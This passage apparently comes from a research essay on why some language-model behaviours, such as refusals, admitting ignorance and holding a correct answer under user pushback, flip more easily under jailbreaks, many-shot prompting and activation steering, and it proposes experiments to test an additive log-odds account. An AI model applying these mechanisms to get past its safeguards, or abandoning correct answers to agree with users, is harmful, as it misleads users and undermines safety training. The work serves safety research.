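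On this description, admitting ignorance should be easy to flip because a single cue, the familiar name, acts on one default, not because many small contributions shift. Adding a well-known name to a question about an obscure person should have a larger effect than 20 small changes of wording. The additive account would predict that admissions of ignorance decline gradually as the number of cues grows. An experiment could distinguish the two by varying how familiar the name is while keeping the rest of the question fixed, then varying the wording while keeping the name fixed.

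In the closest measurements, by Joad and colleagues, the refusals that partly survived the removal of the safety direction were those in which the model lacked information or an ability. A jailbreak that works by suppressing the safety direction should therefore leave a model more willing to give harmful answers, but still fairly willing to admit that it can't answer. Researchers could test this prediction with existing attacks.

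Holding to a correct answer under pushback is a different kind of test because the user names the competing answer. Suppose a model has correctly said that the Colosseum is in Italy, and the user insists that it is in another country. The margin is the lead of "Italy" over the user's answer. If contributions add, the user should need to insist less to move the model to a runner-up, such as "Albania" in Chughtai and colleagues' example, than to a country the model ranks much lower. Repeated objections should also add up, perhaps with later ones adding less, as the examples do in many-shot jailbreaking.

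The obvious rival explanation is that the model has learned to agree with the user. Such a model would accept any proposed answer about equally readily, and the size of the original margin would hardly matter. In a partly similar experiment on copying, Ortu and colleagues often stopped GPT-2 small from repeating a false statement by strengthening two attention heads. This suggests that a few components had a strong effect, but the model was small, had no training as an assistant and faced a statement in the text rather than a user's objection. Neither Joad and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues included pushback in their comparisons.

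### Predictions made in advance

The explanations of the category results all came after the results were known. No one ranked the 11 kinds of harm by leverage and margin before Maple and colleagues ran the attacks. The shared-passage reading of over-refusal also came afterwards. Other studies did make predictions about held-out data, but not quite the predictions needed here.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* comes closest. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements, and filled the prompt with examples of an assistant answering in line with an unwanted personality. They tested five such personalities, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They also pushed the activations towards or away from each one, with a strength $m$. Their formula for the log-odds of the unwanted answer is a sum:

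$$\log \frac{P(\text{unwanted})}{P(\text{usual})} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the starting log-odds, so $-b$ is the margin before any attack. The term $a\,m$ is the effect of the push, and $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ is the combined effect of $N$ examples. The answer flips when the sum reaches zero, which happens at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b - a\,m}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and no push, a behaviour with a margin of 6 and $\gamma = 1$ flips after 36 examples, while one with a margin of 4 and $\gamma = 0.5$ takes 64. So the formula reproduces the main point of the invented example, that a behaviour with a smaller margin can be harder to flip.

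The researchers fitted the formula at some strengths of the push and used it to predict the results at others. The predicted and measured flip points correlated at 0.97. This is good support for the idea that evidence in the prompt and pushes inside the model add in log-odds, at least for simple yes-or-no answers and moderate pushes. The pushes had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini.

But the constants for each behaviour came from attacks on that same behaviour. $\gamma$, for instance, can only be estimated after seeing how quickly the examples work. The study therefore predicted when a behaviour would flip under new conditions, but it did not predict which of several untested behaviours would flip first.

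Helm and colleagues collected responses from 79 models to more than 2,600 prompts and placed models that responded similarly near each other on a map. They then estimated how vulnerable held-back models were from a few of their responses and the known vulnerability of their neighbours. With ten prompts, the best version of the method scored 0.84 at picking out the most vulnerable quarter of models, and with 50 prompts, 0.94. Guessing would score about 0.25, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

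Responses to harmless prompts were about as informative as those to a typical harmful category. Helm and colleagues take this as a sign of a general posture towards requests, rather than separate weaknesses in each category. That fits a shared passage, but there is a simpler explanation. Models from the same developer, or of the same size and age, tend to write alike and to have had similar safety training, so style could reveal vulnerability even if the two share no mechanism. The map did beat a forecast based on the developer alone, which suggests that it captures something more. However, it ranks models, and testing the additive account requires a ranking of behaviours.

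Park and colleagues tested whether they could predict an attack's success under new system prompts. They used the personality prompts to train a simple classifier on Llama 2 13B's activations just before the reply, to tell successful attacks from failed ones. They then applied it to 15 ordinary roles that users had shared online, such as a philosophy tutor or a performance engineer. The same attack's success rate ranged from 4% to 64% across these roles. The classifier scored a successful attack higher than a failed one 89% of the time. Its average score for each role had a correlation of 0.61 with the success rate, compared with 0.94 for the training prompts.

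This shows that the activations partly indicate how close a refusal is to flipping, even under unfamiliar instructions. But this measurement comes after the attack has entered the prompt, so it shows how much margin remains, much like the logit gap at the first word, and doesn't predict how much an attack will reduce it.

### A test that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would rank several behaviours in one model by how easily they should flip, before attacking any of them. The behaviours could include refusing two kinds of harmful request, refusing harmless requests that sound alarming, admitting ignorance, and keeping to a correct answer when the user disputes it. Each behaviour would need the same number of prompts and two clear rival outcomes, so that researchers could measure the margin between them in logits.

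The researchers would next measure how single changes to the prompt, such as a different tone, format or role, affect each behaviour, using the same set of changes for all of them. For each behaviour, they would add up the effects that push towards the unwanted outcome to get a predicted leverage. They would publish two rankings of the behaviours, one by leverage divided by margin and one by margin alone, before applying the changes in combination.

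The additive account would pass this test if the ranking by leverage over margin clearly beat the other ranking and the combined changes had roughly the effect predicted from the single changes. It would fail if the behaviours flipped in a different order, or if combinations did much more or much less than the sum of their parts. Five behaviours can be ordered in 120 ways, so testing even one model would be meaningful, and repeating the test in several models would guard against luck.

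Differences in the amount of safety training could also explain why some refusals flip more easily than others. To test this, researchers could train small models to refuse several invented categories of request, using the same number of examples for each. Some categories would be recognizable from a few words, and others only from the meaning of the whole request. The additive account predicts that refusals that depend on a few replaceable words will flip first, even with equal training.

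The researchers could test whether the cues act separately by holding the refusal direction at its original strength while changing the prompt. If every cue then loses its effect, the cues were all acting through that direction. In that case, a correct ranking would support the arithmetic of leverage and margin, but not the claim that there are many separate contributions. If most cues keep some of their effect, they reach the output by different routes, as the additive account requires.
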